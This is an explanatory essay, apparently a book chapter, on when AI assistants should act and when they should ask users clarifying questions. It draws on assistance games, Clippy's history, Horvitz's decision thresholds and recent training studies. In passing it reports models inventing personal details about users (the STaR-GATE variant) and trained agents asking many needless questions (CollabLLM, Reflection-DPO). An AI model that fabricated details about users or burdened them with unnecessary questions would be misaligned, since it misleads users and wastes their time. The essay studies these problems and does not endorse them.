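For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house together from blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the human's actions. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

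PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did badly. Because the assistant didn't know the plan, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and training, it contributed only about 7% of the house. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, is an extension of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. It separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates how likely each type of block is at each position and predicts what the human will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of moves before it chooses one.

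The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated human. To create the simulated human, they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and combined a model that imitated them with one that planned ahead. The simulated human took about 245 building actions per house when it worked alone and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 26% of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built only 3% and saved the simulated human about four actions.

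Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, which came in random order, they worked alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

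This assistant can't ask questions in words. It watches the human mark out the foundation and then digs it, since digging takes little knowledge of the finished house. If it builds the walls too high and the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant breaks the rest. Participants were impressed by how well it learned from such corrections. The experiment is therefore good evidence for acting first. It also fits the theory, because a correction helps the assistant tell possible goals apart, just as an answer does, and can be quicker to give.

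But a misplaced block is easy to correct. The human sees it at once and removes it with a single action, and nobody outside the game knows about it. The participants also had an exact plan in front of them, which few people have when they book a holiday.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that most current training discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. An assistant rewarded at the end of a whole conversation would have a reason to ask them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that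 the same pair play repeatedly.

### An assistant trained to be its user

A more radical way to reduce questions is to train a separate model for each person. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a language model that learns to emulate one user's personality, values and preferences. It would learn from the user's emails, chats and other records, and keep updating its parameters as it worked. Branwen has founded a start-up to build it, and describes a first prototype trained on his own writing, including more than a million chat messages.

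Branwen presents this as an assistance game in which the model can always ask its *principal*, the person it acts for, about a possible action. Disagreement among several copies of the model, each trained slightly differently, would show when it was unsure. After asking, the model would train on the answer so that it didn't have to ask again. Branwen expects many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. He sees every interruption as a burden, but aims for "zero wasted interruptions" rather than none at all.

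He also doubts that recording more of a person's life would make questions unnecessary. Daily life is predictable, he writes, and people seldom do anything unusual enough to reveal their deeper preferences. The forty business flights are a small example of such predictable behavior.

To support the plan, Branwen cites the mathematical guarantees for DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011 and that addresses a weakness of ordinary imitation. A model that learns by copying an expert is trained only on situations the expert encountered. A small mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. Laidlaw and colleagues had this problem with their simulated builders. The models that only imitated people predicted single actions well, but the best of them finished 71% of a house in twenty minutes, compared with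 95% for real people.

DAgger lets the learner act, then asks the expert what they would have done in the situations the learner reached. It adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. This improves the worst case. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, and the learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction *ε* of the situations used to measure it. With ordinary imitation, the extra loss can grow as *T*²*ε*, because one early mistake may spoil everything after it. With DAgger, the bound is roughly *uTε*, where *u* measures how much a single mistake can add to the loss over the rest of the task. For fifty decisions and an error rate of 1%, the first bound is 25 mistakes, and the second is half a mistake if *u* is 1.

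That guarantee is much weaker for mistakes that are hard to undo. If one wrong step can ruin all the steps that follow, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's bound is no better than ordinary imitation's. Basic DAgger also needs the expert to label every situation it collects, so the bound limits the number of mistakes but not the number of questions. Later versions ask only when the learner is uncertain or the situation is risky, which is closer to what Branwen wants. The theorem still gives some support for asking, since the learner improves by getting the person's answer in situations their records don't cover, such as a first trip at the traveller's own expense.

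Branwen claims that asking in this way "can get us to >99% autonomy". He thinks reaching about 100% would require solving the long-term problem of aligning AI with human values. He gives no data for the 99% figure, and it doesn't follow from DAgger's bound. It isn't absurd, though, because an assistant that made 500 decisions a day and checked 1% of them with the user would ask five questions a day, which is about what he predicts.

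We can also expect the last 1% to remain for a more ordinary reason. Branwen wants users to keep developing their ideals and personalities, and people who do will keep forming preferences that their model hasn't learned. A percentage also counts every decision equally, so the one decision in 100 that an assistant can't handle correctly without asking might be whether to accept a job in another city.

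## Microsoft's Office Assistant and the calculation of when to ask

An assistant that handles most decisions alone needs a way to pick out the few it should ask about. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, published a rule for this in 1999, after six years of research on software that guesses what its users need. By then Microsoft had put part of that research into the Office Assistant, an animated character, better known as Clippy, that many users had come to loathe.

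### Guessing what a stuck user needs

Horvitz and his colleagues started the Lumière project in 1993 to help people who get stuck in programs such as Excel. Before building their models, they tested whether human experts could give this help (Horvitz, Breese et al., *The Lumiere Project*, 1998). Excel experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice that appeared on a monitor beside it. The experts weren't told what tasks the users were working on, and the users thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

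The experts could work out what a user was trying to do, sometimes after initial confusion, but they were usually unsure. Their bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and started experimenting with whatever feature it mentioned. The expert then saw the user trying that feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts grew more cautious and began their advice with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

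Like Fin's workers, these experts had ordinary human understanding, and they knew the program well. Much of their uncertainty must have come from what the screen didn't show, and asking the user one question would often have removed it. But a modern assistant with access to someone's mail and calendar has far more information than a spreadsheet provides, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how often such an assistant would have to ask.

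The researchers listed signs that a user needs help, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing the last action. They connected these signs to users' needs in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with numbers for how strongly each cause affects the probability of its effects. Wanting help makes a pause more likely, but so does a ringing phone. Suppose users want help 10% of the time, and pause in 60% of those moments and 20% of all others. A pause then raises the probability that the user wants help from 10% to 25%. If a search through the menus is five times as likely when the user wants help, and the two signs are otherwise unrelated, seeing both raises the probability to about 63%.

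The team's prototype for Excel covered about 40 kinds of problem and kept a lasting record of each user's skills. It estimated what help the user needed and how likely they were to want it at that moment. When that likelihood passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the advice. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes a "volume control" in the window, a slider that users could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more" to change the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the prototype didn't offer help again until its best guesses had changed.

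Horvitz and colleagues had experimented with calculating the value of information, and they wrote that "we can simply ask users about their goals and needs". For Excel, however, they concentrated on a prototype that watched users and waited for them to type a query, without asking what they were trying to do.

### From Lumière to Clippy

The Office Assistant went on sale in January 1997 with only some of these features.

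| | Lumière's Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each Office program, in less depth |
| The user's skills | A lasting record | No record |
| The user's actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed queries | Combined with the user's actions | Analysed separately from them |
| Unrequested help | When the estimated likelihood passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule called for a tip |

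Lumière's probability calculations helped only users who opened the assistant themselves. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* gives the example of someone who clicks Print, then Cancel, then Print again, and who should be offered help with printing when they click the character. The Office team added a separate, fairly simple set of rules to decide when the character should offer tips uninvited. Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they expected the tips to distract people.

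They were right to worry. Users soon lost patience with lines like "It looks like you're writing a letter", according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026). BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?* recalls that Clippy often offered help with the most basic tasks. Salon (1997) also blamed inflated expectations. People expect more from a program that talks like a person and is supposed to understand their needs, and they find unrequested bad advice more annoying than no advice.

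Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in April 2001. To promote the new version of Office, it launched a website where visitors could shoot rubber bands at Clippy. According to Computerwoche, the site drew about 22 million page views. Microsoft removed the character entirely in Office 2007.

Luke Swartz, a student at Stanford, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment to find out whether the idea was bad or Microsoft had carried it out badly. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes his thesis, which described Clippy as "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Horvitz told Salon that the complaints were mostly about an immature implementation. This defence has some merit, because a fixed rule offers help with the hundredth letter just as it did with the first, although ninety-nine refusals are strong evidence that the user doesn't want any. Since the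 public used only the cut-down version, Clippy's failure is weak evidence against inferring needs from behaviour, but better evidence that people resent help they have to keep refusing.

### Delegation or direct control

The month the Office Assistant went on sale, two computer scientists debated whether software should act for its users at all. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built agents that learned a user's habits and took over some of the work. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for *direct manipulation*, in which users act on visible objects on the screen, see the result at once and can reverse it. A magazine printed excerpts from the debate as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

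Shneiderman showed the audience FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or too old, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. He argued that people who choose this way feel in control and therefore take responsibility for the result. FilmFinder also suits someone who has no idea what to watch, because they can form a preference while moving the sliders.

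Maes replied that people have too much to do and the web changes too quickly for anyone to keep track of it. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the repair to someone else. She thought users sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and have an agent suggest a film.

The car repair example is a good argument for delegation, but a weaker one for delegation without questions. Nearly every owner wants the same thing from a repair, a working car. And a mechanic who finds that the repair will cost more than the car is worth will normally phone the owner before continuing.

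An agent can do some delegated tasks without asking questions because the user has already stated the preferences that matter. Maes's own group built the Kasbah agents, which bought and sold second-hand goods for people at MIT. A user with a U2 album to sell could tell the agent to start at $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and lower the price only near the end, and then leave it to haggle alone.

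When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page the user doesn't want to read. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. She and Shneiderman also agreed on more than the debate's title suggests. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts in the background, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She attributed the remaining disagreement partly to Shneiderman's users being mostly professionals with well-organised data, while her own were untrained people using the web.

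### "Tell me" and "do it"

Maes had already proposed a way to share control. Her 1994 article, which Brandeis University's *Agents* summarises, presented agents that handled email, meetings, news and entertainment. Her agents used two confidence thresholds, and *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how these worked for email and meetings.

The agent recorded each situation it observed and what the user did. When a new email arrived, it searched its memory for the most similar situations, perhaps the closest five. When comparing them, it gave more weight to features that had predicted the user's actions well, such as the sender's name. Each of the five counted as a vote for the action the user had taken, and closer matches counted for more. The agent predicted the action with the highest total. Its confidence was high when it had many close matches and they mostly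 agreed.

If the confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. If it passed a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without approval and listed the action in a report for the user to read later. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action. They might let the agent file a newsletter at 70% confidence but require 95% before it declined a meeting, because declining is harder to undo.

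Maes and Kozierok tested seven meeting agents on several months' worth of scheduling problems with simulated users. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Real people are less consistent, so Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to learn from them. The method also needs repetitive behaviour, so an agent that has watched someone answer a thousand meeting invitations may still have no similar case to draw on when that person is invited to a former colleague's funeral.

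Between the two thresholds, the agent asks the user for approval rather than for the fact it lacks. The thresholds also depend on how much certainty the user considers enough.

### Horvitz's thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz calculates thresholds from how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His example is LookOut, a program that read the user's open email and offered to schedule any meeting the email mentioned. Its text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or see the calendar.

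The program can act (*A*) or not act (¬*A*), and the user may have the goal in question (*G*) or not (¬*G*). Each of the four possible outcomes has a *utility*, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user. The utilities in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program opens the calendar | *u*(*A*, *G*) = 1 | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) = 0 |
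| Program does nothing | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) = 0.4 | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) = 0.8 |

If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- acting: *p* *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)
- not acting: *p* *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

The program should choose whichever is higher. They are equal at the threshold

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*),

where *H* = *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) is the harm done by unwanted help and *B* = *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*) is the benefit of wanted help. In the example, *H* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.6, so the program should open the calendar if *p* is above about 57%.

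The threshold depends on the circumstances. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar is less likely to cover what the user is reading. If that raised *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) from 0 to 0.4, the threshold would fall to 40%. An interruption is worse when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

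Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user, which he calls dialog (*D*). Asking takes time, so it is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants help, but much better than acting if the user doesn't. Suppose that *u*(*D*, *G*) is 0.9 and *u*(*D*, ¬*G*) is 0.7. The program should then do nothing if *p* is below about 17%, ask if *p* is between about 17% and 87.5%, and act if *p* is above 87.5%. If questions are irritating enough, the program should never ask. For example, if asking were worth only 0.5 whether or not the user wanted help, the program should go back to the single threshold of 57%.

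LookOut's users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. The program was also designed to make bad guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the likely week. It waited longer before offering help with long messages because people take longer to read them. If the user said "go away", its animated character nodded and vanished.

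### A simpler rule for tasks the user has requested

LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted help. Someone who has told an assistant to book dinner certainly wants help, and the uncertainty is about which dinner they want. The calculation is simpler if the assistant only has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking first.

Let *p* be the probability that the best guess is right, *v* the value of a right result, *L* the loss from a wrong one, and *c* the cost to the user of a question that settles the matter. Acting at once is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking is worth *v* − *c*, because the answer always leads to the right result. So the assistant should ask when

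*v* − *c* > *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which simplifies to

**(1 − *p*)(*v* + *L*) > *c*.**

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference between a right result and a wrong one. This product is the value of information from the assistance game.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure and the interruption of asking reduces utility by 1. If *v* + *L* is 100, the user's answer adds an expected 5, so the assistant should ask. If *v* + *L* is 10, the answer adds only 0.5, so the assistant should act without asking. The break-even point is 20. An assistant that is equally sure which restaurant the user wants for a Tuesday lunch and for a wedding could therefore be right to ask only about the wedding.

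In other words, the assistant should act without asking only when *p* is at least 1 − *c*/(*v* + *L*). With *c* still at 1, it needs 90% confidence when *v* + *L* is 10, 99% when it is 100, and 99.9% when it is 1,000. As inference improves, the assistant should therefore stop asking about minor tasks long before it stops asking about major ones. This fits the weak claim about autonomy. The strong claim also requires that the assistant never become confident enough to act without asking on some important tasks, which no formula can establish.

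### What the inequality leaves out

Many questions leave the assistant still unsure of the right result. If an answer raises the probability of a right result from *p* to only *r*, the assistant should ask when (*r* − *p*)(*v* + *L*) > *c*. With *v* + *L* at 100, a question that takes the assistant from 95% to 97% is worth 2, while one that takes it to certainty is worth 5. A host who hasn't yet formed a preference may even give an answer and then change it on seeing the menu.

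The rule also relies on the assistant being *calibrated*, meaning that when it is 95% sure, it is right 95% of the time. If it is 95% sure but right only 80% of the time, and *v* + *L* is 10, a question is worth 2, but the assistant calculates 0.5 and doesn't ask. The Lumière experiments show how such overconfidence can grow, since the experts took users' obedience as proof that they had guessed correctly. An assistant that counts every booking without a complaint as a success will make the same mistake with a user who is too busy to complain.

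Finally, how much a question annoys the user depends on how many came before it. If the first question of the day causes 1 unit of annoyance, the second 2 and so on, and each answer is worth 4.5 units to the user, the assistant should ask four questions and stop. If every question caused only 1 unit, it would ask all day. When annoyance builds up, the assistant can't judge each task separately, because it has to save its questions for the tasks where they are worth most.

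### Uncertainty that does not go away

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision*, a paper for an October 2026 conference, that an assistant may also need to know where its uncertainty comes from. Their example is a proactive home assistant. Suppose one such assistant has watched its user for months and estimates a 70% chance that the user wants the lights dimmed, while another has just arrived and reaches the same 70% from what people in general do. An and colleagues would let an assistant adjust the lights if it had often seen this user's preference in the same situation, but only suggest the change if the situation was new.

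The source of the uncertainty also affects what to ask. An assistant that doesn't know the user's habits might ask whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. One that knows the habits but not the situation might ask whether the user is working at the screen. If a sensor is unreliable, the assistant should wait for another reading instead of asking. Users could set an "asking budget" to deal with annoyance that builds up. They could also say when they don't want interruptions.

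Sometimes the uncertainty remains after months of observation because the person's choices really do vary. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant should then stop looking for a single preference. It could choose the most reversible option, rotate among acceptable ones, or ask only if much is at stake. They have not tested these ideas on users, but the inequality helps to show when each makes sense:

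- **Rotating** suits a user who likes several options equally. No choice among them is a mistake, so a question has nothing to prevent. An assistant could vary the music at breakfast for years without asking.
- **Choosing the most reversible option** reduces *L*. A refundable train ticket may be worth a few dollars more if the user often changes plans, because a wrong guess then costs little.
- **Asking** is worthwhile if the user does care which option they get today and a wrong choice would cost more than the question.

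However, the advice to ask only when much is at stake may be too cautious. Suppose someone drinks tea on some mornings and coffee on others, and an assistant can never predict the choice with more than 60% accuracy. Yesterday's answer doesn't help today, so there is little point in storing it, but asking "Tea or coffee?" still settles today's drink. At 60% confidence and a cost of 1, the question is worth asking whenever *v* + *L* is above 2.5, which is not much. The better reason to ask less often is that the person may get sick of hearing the question every morning.

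An assistant can't always work out what to do by asking questions. Two people who share a home may want different temperatures, and the assistant may already know exactly what each of them wants. For conflicts like this, An and colleagues suggest pointing out the disagreement, proposing a compromise that is easy to undo, or following a rule the household has already agreed on.

Random variation is also hard to distinguish from a pattern the assistant can't detect. The tea drinker may switch to coffee after every bad night's sleep, but the choice would look random to an assistant with no record of their sleep. Asking which drink they want works in either case, while asking why their choice varies could reveal a pattern that makes later questions unnecessary.

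## Experiments in which language models interview their users

LookOut could ask its users only whether they wanted to schedule a meeting, but a language model can ask about anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023, tested whether this ability helps a model learn what real people want. In its method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model interviews a user and then predicts the user's choices.

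### A five-minute interview

To interview a user, the model reads a short description of what it has to learn, such as which online articles the user likes, along with all the questions and answers so far. It writes the question that it predicts will reveal the most, the user answers, and the process repeats with the longer transcript. After five minutes, the user answers yes or no to each of a set of test cases, and the model estimates the probability of each yes from the transcript alone. If it gives an article 80%, it scores 0.8 if the user wants to read the article and 0.2 if not.

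Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. An open question, such as what hobbies the user enjoys and why, can bring out a lot at once but may be hard to answer. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the user likes articles about health, is easier to answer but narrower. For the third kind, the model invents an example, such as an article about fusion cooking, and asks the user to judge it. These examples can raise cases the user would not have thought of. The researchers also let some people chat freely with the model, but it started repeating itself or lost track of the task.

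The interviews covered three subjects. For article recommendation, the closest to a personal assistant's work, users judged 16 newspaper and magazine pieces. For moral reasoning, they judged 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread. For email validation, they decided which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses, a task that tests what people believe more than what they want.

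Interviewing users is useful only if their answers differ. The researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly. The average was 0.77, about what a 77-to-23 split would produce. With that split, a model that always predicted the majority answer would be wrong for about 23% of people.

Each of the 388 participants used one method for one subject, in groups of about 20 to 30. Instead of being interviewed, some spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups labelled real examples, which the software picked at random for one group and to cover different topics for the other. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plan before collecting data. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old.

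### Where interviews helped and where they did not

Open questions did significantly better than every alternative for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs for the loaf of bread. Participants generally found being interviewed no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially if they only had to answer yes or no.

The main score rewarded methods that learned quickly. When only the predictions at the end of the five minutes were counted, the interviews still usually did better, but often not by a significant margin. Much of their advantage therefore came from learning faster. The result for email addresses is also partly due to a weak alternative, because the written paragraphs made the model's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in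 .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

People also left out more than they realized. Those who wrote about their reading tastes first rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. This is good evidence that users can't avoid questions just by giving fuller instructions.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed what people wanted. Participants who talked to the model answered the test cases much as those who wrote paragraphs did. This suggests that the model did not manipulate them, although shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, and writing a paragraph may itself change someone's mind.

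GATE has no step for deciding whether to ask the user anything. Its designers say they aim to balance accurate predictions against the user's effort, much like the rule for asking derived from Horvitz's work, but every interview in the experiments lasted up to five minutes. That is a short time to spend on a news feed someone will read for years, but far too long for one Friday dinner.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

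GATE's model asked questions because it was instructed to. Without such instructions, language models have tended to guess what the user wants, and the usual way of training them is a likely cause. Human raters, or a *reward model* that imitates them, compare several replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more common. The raters judge only that single turn of the conversation, so they never answer a question or see how the model would have used the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to favour complete answers that assume too much.

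Suppose 100 people ask the same question about football, and 60 mean soccer while 40 mean the American game. An answer about soccer immediately satisfies 60 people. Asking which kind they mean doesn't satisfy anyone at first, but it could lead to a good answer for all 100.

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters answer the model's question, read its final reply and judge that reply rather than the question. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is ranked higher, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. In tests with simulated raters, this method improved a standard measure of answer quality by 4% to 5%, and the model's decisions about when to ask by 3%.

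Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found that questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies in a public set of training data and 18.35% of the rejected ones. This doesn't prove that the raters disliked questions, since the replies that contained them may have been worse in other ways. But when the researchers trained a small model on these preferences, it became steadily less likely to ask clarifying or follow-up questions at the points where people did. An earlier stage of training, in which the model only imitated example replies, had no such effect.

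Models also often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, all now old, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

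Background passages from Wikipedia made the models in this test even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie think the passages acted as a sign that the question had an answer. An assistant with access to a full mailbox could make the same mistake by treating a large record as complete.

Telling a model to ask more questions has limited benefit. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more in conversations about emotional support, the share of its replies with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters, but the questions still often came at the wrong moments. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models told to clarify either questioned every request or asked something too vague to help. They instead train a model with two separate rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the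 correct answer and the other on whether the request needed a question.

### Rewarding questions for what they lead to

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, were among the first to train a model to ask about preferences. Their method uses invented people and works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads a task, such as recommending a book, and a description of an invented person. It writes an ideal reply for that person.
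2. A smaller model sees the task but not the description. It asks up to three questions, and another model answers in the role of the person.
3. The researchers run ten of these conversations for each pairing of a task and a person. They keep the one that makes the ideal reply most probable, as judged by the original small model.
4. They train the small model on the questions from the best conversations and on the replies it writes after them, and then begin another round.

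After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. A variant trained only on the questions lost the ability to reply and just kept asking. Another variant, trained on GPT-4's ideal replies, learned to make things up about the user, because those replies contained personal details that the questions had not uncovered.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward any reply, whether a question or an answer, according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. If *m* is the model's reply and *g* is the user's goal, which the model can't see, the reward is

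reward(*m*) = E[*R*(conversation so far + *m* + future turns; *g*)].

E is the average over possible continuations. *R* is a score for completing the task plus a score for engaging the user, minus a penalty for the amount of text. To estimate the average, a second model plays the user for the next few turns. The researchers then train the assistant to produce replies with high rewards.

One example shows why looking ahead matters. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately but wrongly assumes that the user wants to remove common words such as "the". The other asks about the details first. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, since the first had the wrong code and the second had none. The second reply scored clearly higher only when the reward included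 the next two or three turns.

CollabLLM raised scores on writing, coding and mathematics by an average of 18.5% compared with the same small model instructed to ask questions. These are relative gains from a low starting point. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The training also led to unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. It also asked about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. If one request in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about five useful questions and 25 needless ones in every 100 requests, while GPT-4o would ask one or two useful questions and four needless ones. Which is better depends on how much trouble a wrong guess causes, and for everyday errands many users would choose GPT-4o.

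### Making breakfast for a stranger

Errands also take several steps, and a question may become relevant only halfway through. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) puts an assistant in a simulated kitchen to make breakfast for one of 16 invented people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or iced tea, and five or six of them apply to any one breakfast.

Their training method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher model that has the list of preferences and a student model that doesn't. The student makes breakfast, and at each step the teacher produces the action it would have taken, as the expert does in DAgger. The student can't learn just by copying these actions, because if the teacher adds almonds to one person's cereal, the student might learn to add them to everyone's.

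So when the two disagree, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action, such as which toppings the person likes. The method then calculates how useful the question is:

usefulness = P(teacher's action, given the question) − P(teacher's action),

where P is the probability that the student gives to the action. If the question is useful enough, it becomes the move the student should have made. If not, the student learns the teacher's action, provided that it already considered that action reasonably likely. Otherwise the method skips the step. Finally, the student trains on pairs of moves, learning to prefer the better move to the one it originally made.

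The table shows the results for people who did not appear in training.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained with a version of STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| No special training | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Writes out its reasoning before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained with Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
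| Teacher, with the list of preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

These figures help separate missing information from missing ability. The teacher, which had the list of preferences, scored about 37 percentage points higher than the assistant that never asked. Even the teacher failed on about a third of the preferences, for example by making toast and leaving off the butter. A better model than the Llama 3.1 used here would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still lack information about a new user's preferences, such as whether they wanted oat milk.

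The first few questions also helped more than later ones. Reflection-DPO asked 9.5 questions and satisfied 14.3 percentage points more of the preferences than an assistant that never asked, or about 1.5 points per question. An assistant that asked before every action used another 13 questions and gained 7.9 more points, or about 0.6 per question. The comparison is rough because only Reflection-DPO had special training. The assistant that always asked also wasted questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

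Still, nearly ten questions is too many for a task as simple as making toast, which most people would rather do themselves. Reflection-DPO does not penalize questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it asks more than it needs to. They suggest adding a penalty and learning from earlier breakfasts with the same person. Tests with user histories measure how much such records help.

### How often models ask

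*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model scored the replies, deducting points for faults such as asking only a generic question. The average score was 12.8%, and twelve models scored below 10%. The researchers also found that most models tended not to ask questions, though the scores don't measure how often they asked.

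The exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.9% and asked questions in a large majority of cases. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about a third of the available points, so newer models don't always ask more. Almost any addition to the request lowered the older model's score, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant.

A low score isn't always a fault. As Sturgeon and colleagues point out, an experienced user may know a request is vague and still prefer the best possible answer immediately. Answering without asking first is more suitable for a chat reply than for booking a plane ticket.

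In newer measurements, models ask more questions, but how often they ask varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on agents that carried out vague office tasks on a simulated company network and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, and by then they may already have acted on a wrong guess.

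Models that ask more questions do not necessarily ask better ones. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked about more than it needed to in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault across all the models was packing several questions into one.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) tested five models on questions from which the researchers had removed the thing being asked about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time, and guessed the rest of the time. They almost always answered the complete questions, so the missing information did affect their behavior.

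Special training can make these rates much higher. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that leads an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, the agent chooses correctly between asking and acting 84% of the time. The low rates in ordinary models therefore seem to come mostly from how companies train them.

### Simulated users and real people

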